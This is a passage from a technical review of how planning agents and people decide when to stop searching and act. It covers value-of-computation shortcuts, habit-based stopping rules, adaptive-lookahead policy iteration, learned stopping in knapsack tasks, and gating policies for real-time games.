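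The usual shortcut is to value each computation as if it were the last one before the decision, which can prevent a search that is worth doing. Suppose the agent checks the corridor one cell at a time, at a cost of 0.01 per cell, and the obstacle, if there is one, is equally likely to be in any of the five cells. If the first cell is clear, the chance that the corridor is open rises from 50% to 56%, and Right is worth 0.33, which is still less than Left. If the first cell is blocked, Left is also better. The first check can't change the decision, so its value under the shortcut is zero and the agent never starts. But searching until it finds the obstacle or runs out of cells takes four checks on average, which cost 0.04 and gain 0.095.

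*MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) reports that this is common in tree search, where a single sample often has zero value. Russell and Wefald also showed that the assumption fails in general, but their Othello program still used it and soundly beat a standard alpha-beta search with the same evaluation function, while expanding significantly fewer nodes.

Lin and colleagues also use the shortcut. Their planner keeps an upper limit on the cost of each action and lowers it as planning continues. To predict the effect of one more round, they assume that each limit will fall by no more than it did in the last round, and estimate how likely the recommended action is to change. They tested the method in a simulated windy grid of 100 by 100 cells, where moving and planning both added to the agent's total cost. It beat every simpler rule at every planning cost they tried, including rules that plan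 for a fixed number of rounds and then act, with the best number of rounds for that cost.

The method did much less well when the wind also moved the agent during planning. It sometimes planned for too long, leaving the agent far from the goal, whereas planning for one to three rounds at the start was close to optimal. Predicting several rounds of planning ahead made the method worse because prediction errors accumulated. Errors in a model of the world accumulate in the same way when a planner looks ahead.

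### Falling back on habit

People also have to decide when to stop thinking ahead, and some psychologists model this with a similar rule. In a plan-until-habit model, a person simulates a few steps and then relies on habit, a stored value learned from past rewards, for everything beyond. This stored value corresponds to the leaf value in a tree search.

Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, derive a stopping rule for this model. Let σ be the uncertainty (the standard deviation) in the value of a path, all of which comes from the habit value at its end. Simulating one more step pushes the habit value one step further away, and discounting reduces the uncertainty to γσ. The step is therefore expected to shift the estimate by a random amount with variance $(1-\gamma^2)\sigma^2$. If m is the new estimate,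 μ the old one and M the value of the best other path, the step is worth

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(m, M)\right] - \max(\mu, M).$$

The reward the agent gives up by taking a search step is the time the step takes multiplied by the agent's average reward per unit of time. The agent extends the path for which a step is worth most, and stops searching when that step is worth less than the reward given up.

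For example, suppose the best path is worth 0.5, another is worth 0.4 with σ = 0.5, and γ = 0.9. Simulating one more step of the second path is worth about 0.046. If a step takes a fifth of a second and the agent averages a reward of 0.1 per second, that time is worth 0.02, so the agent should take the step. As the agent gains experience, its habits become more reliable. Once σ falls to 0.25, the step is worth only about 0.011, so the agent should stop and act. Similarly, halving B in the formula for the best depth lowers that depth by about 0.6 levels.

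This rule takes little computation. The value of a step depends only on the path itself and the best competing path, so the agent can store and reuse it until one of them changes. But the rule values each step as if it were the last.

Sezener and colleagues compare the model with several findings about people and animals. Behaviour shifts from planning to habit as training continues, and the model predicts that this shift is gradual and that time pressure makes planning shallower. In an earlier experiment with a three-step task, people who had 700 milliseconds to decide switched to habit sooner than people who had 2,000. In the model, later steps are unlikely to make a sequence of moves the best one after a large loss, which could explain why people stop considering a sequence when they meet such a loss.

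The simulations do not test the stopping rule, though. Sezener and colleagues used the model to decide which path to extend, but set the number of steps in advance or drew it at random. They note that even in very short tasks, people sometimes missed the best sequence when it contained a large loss, possibly because they stopped early when further thought seemed unhelpful.

*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests people adjust how deeply they search. Participants watched a pattern of disks scroll down a touchscreen and traced the path with the most reward. Under pressure, they preferred to look less far ahead or replan less often, without reducing the precision of their calculations.

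### Different depths in different states

A planner that has to solve a whole environment can also save computation by searching deeply only in the states that need it. *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (Rosenberg, Hallak and colleagues, 2022) does this with policy iteration. Standard policy iteration improves the policy by looking one step ahead in every state. Looking h steps ahead divides the upper bound on the number of rounds by h, but the computation in each round grows exponentially with h.

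Their motivating example is a chain like the corridor, with a reward only at the far end and an exit in every state. If the agent starts with a policy that always exits, one-step improvement corrects one state per round, working back from the reward. A ten-step lookahead corrects ten states per round, so a chain of 1,000 states takes 100 rounds instead of 1,000. But only about ten states benefit in any round. With two actions, searching ten steps ahead everywhere evaluates about a million leaves per round. Searching two to ten steps ahead in the nine states that need it, and one step elsewhere, evaluates about 4,000 leaves per round and takes the same number of rounds.

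Rosenberg and colleagues give two algorithms for choosing the states. Threshold-based lookahead policy iteration (TLPI) starts from a target κ, the factor by which the largest error should shrink in each round. It looks one step ahead in every state, then checks how far each result is from the optimal value. States that miss the target get a deeper search of h steps, where h is the smallest depth with $\gamma^h \le \kappa$. If θ is the largest share of states that need this, and all transitions are deterministic, one round takes about

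$$S\left(A + \theta A^h\right)$$

operations instead of $SA^h$. For 900 states, four actions, h = 4 and θ = 10%, that is about 27,000 instead of 230,000. The proven limit on the number of rounds is the same as for a planner that looks h−1 steps ahead everywhere.

Quantile-based lookahead policy iteration (QLPI) fixes the amount of computation instead. The user chooses what share of states is searched to each depth, and the algorithm searches deepest from the states whose values are furthest from optimal.

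Both algorithms need the optimal values, which the planner is trying to find. Rosenberg and colleagues prove that an approximation is enough, but the algorithms must then search deeply in more states. TLPI is more sensitive to approximation errors because it compares the values themselves with a threshold, whereas QLPI needs only a roughly correct ranking of the states.

They tested TLPI and QLPI on a maze of 30 by 30 squares with four rooms, four goals and a trap, at γ = 0.98. They counted simulator calls until the planner found the optimal values. Among fixed depths of one to seven, an intermediate depth needed the fewest calls. TLPI needed about as few calls as that depth for every target they tried, and QLPI needed about as few or significantly fewer. QLPI still matched the best fixed depth when it estimated the optimal values by merging blocks of squares and solving the smaller maze,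 even counting the calls for that step.

A version of QLPI with neural networks learned to play four Atari video games. It ranked each state against states from its recent experience, and used a previously trained agent without lookahead to approximate the optimal values. For the same training time, it scored higher than every fixed depth from zero to three on Video Pinball and Tutankham, and about the same as the best fixed depth on Solaris and Berzerk. Its main practical benefit is probably that nobody has to find the best depth by trial and error.

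### Learning when to stop

An agent can also learn its stopping rule from experience. In Kevin Wang's *Dynamic Thinker* (2025), a neural network chooses every step of a tree search, and one of its options is to stop searching and act. Each step carries a fixed penalty, like c in the formula for the best depth, and training maximises the reward minus these penalties.

Wang tested the agent on small knapsack problems, in which it chooses from nine items to pack the most valuable load within a weight limit. A perfect load earns 1. With 0.002 deducted for each search step, the agent earned a net 0.933, using three steps per decision on average. The best agent with a fixed number of steps used nine and earned 0.900. The learned rule depended on the task. In the basic version, the agent didn't search before its first choice and searched more as it went on. When a perfect load earned a bonus of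 2, so that one early mistake could lose the bonus, it often used the maximum number of search steps before its first choice.

The agent did not always find a good rule for how long to search. With the bonus of 2 and no penalty for searching, it earned 2.672, less than the 2.767 of the best fixed search. With a penalty of 0.0005 per step, it earned 2.789 even after the penalty was subtracted. The lower score without a penalty must come from training, because the best possible agent could search the same way in both cases and would do at least as well without the penalty. At the highest penalty, 0.008, the agent also did worse than the best fixed search in both versions with a bonus.

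### When the world does not wait

In many settings, the planner needs no explicit penalty for computing time, because the world keeps changing while it searches. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish et al., 2026) studies this in real-time versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake. The planner is an AlphaZero-style search that runs 32 simulations per frame. At each decision, the agent chooses to plan for one to four frames. While it waits, it acts using only the planner's neural network, which takes about two milliseconds. The search simulates those same quick moves, so it plans for the state the game will be in when the planned action is ready.

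They also used two board games played against the clock, Hex on an 11-by-11 board and Go on a 9-by-9 board. The position doesn't change while a player runs simulations, but each simulation uses one unit of the player's time. A player who runs out has to finish the game using the neural network's quick moves.

Muppidi and colleagues use a second, much smaller network, called a gating policy, to decide how long to plan. It receives the state of the game, the planner's internal features and its estimate of the state's value. They first trained the planner and froze it, then trained the gate by reinforcement learning on the score alone. Running the gate takes far less time than a search, so it adds almost no delay. They compared the gated planner with planners that always use the same budget, over 100 episodes per game. The scores for Hex and Go are the average share of points in head-to-head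 games.

| Game | Best fixed budget | Its score | Score with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3 frames | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 3 frames | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 1 frame | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 128 simulations | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 64 simulations | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the three video games, the planner runs 32 simulations per frame whatever budget it chooses, so the gains come from choosing when to plan deeply. In Tetris, the gate reacted at once when the board was nearly empty and planned for two or four frames when it was crowded. It never chose three frames, even though that was the best fixed budget. In Pac-Man, it reacted quickly when a ghost was close and planned longer when the ghosts were far away. In Hex and Go, it searched more when it had more time left.

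The gain in Tetris looks solid, but those in Pac-Man and Snake are less certain. When Muppidi and colleagues reran the unchanged gate as a baseline for another test, it scored 2,246 in Pac-Man and 15.18 in Snake, only 4% and 2% above the best fixed budgets. In Tetris it scored 44.0, still far above the best fixed budget.

The gate also worked without retraining when the game ran on one graphics processor and the planner on another, as long as the hardware was fast enough. On the slowest processor, the Tetris planner missed its deadline 0.05% of the time at eight frames per second and 51% of the time at twelve.

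Muppidi and colleagues chose the set of budgets by hand for each game. The gate can't improve the planner it controls, and the quality of that planner and the speed of the hardware may matter more than the gate. In a separate test, the same Tetris planner scored 85.0 with a fixed delay of two frames and 128 simulations, which is twice the computing per frame that the gate had. This comparison is only suggestive, because the Snake scores in that test were about a sixth of those in the main test.

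The method also needs a perfect simulator, because the planner has to predict where its own quick moves will take the game while it searches. With a learned model, the game would move further during a longer search, and the prediction of where it had moved to would be less accurate.
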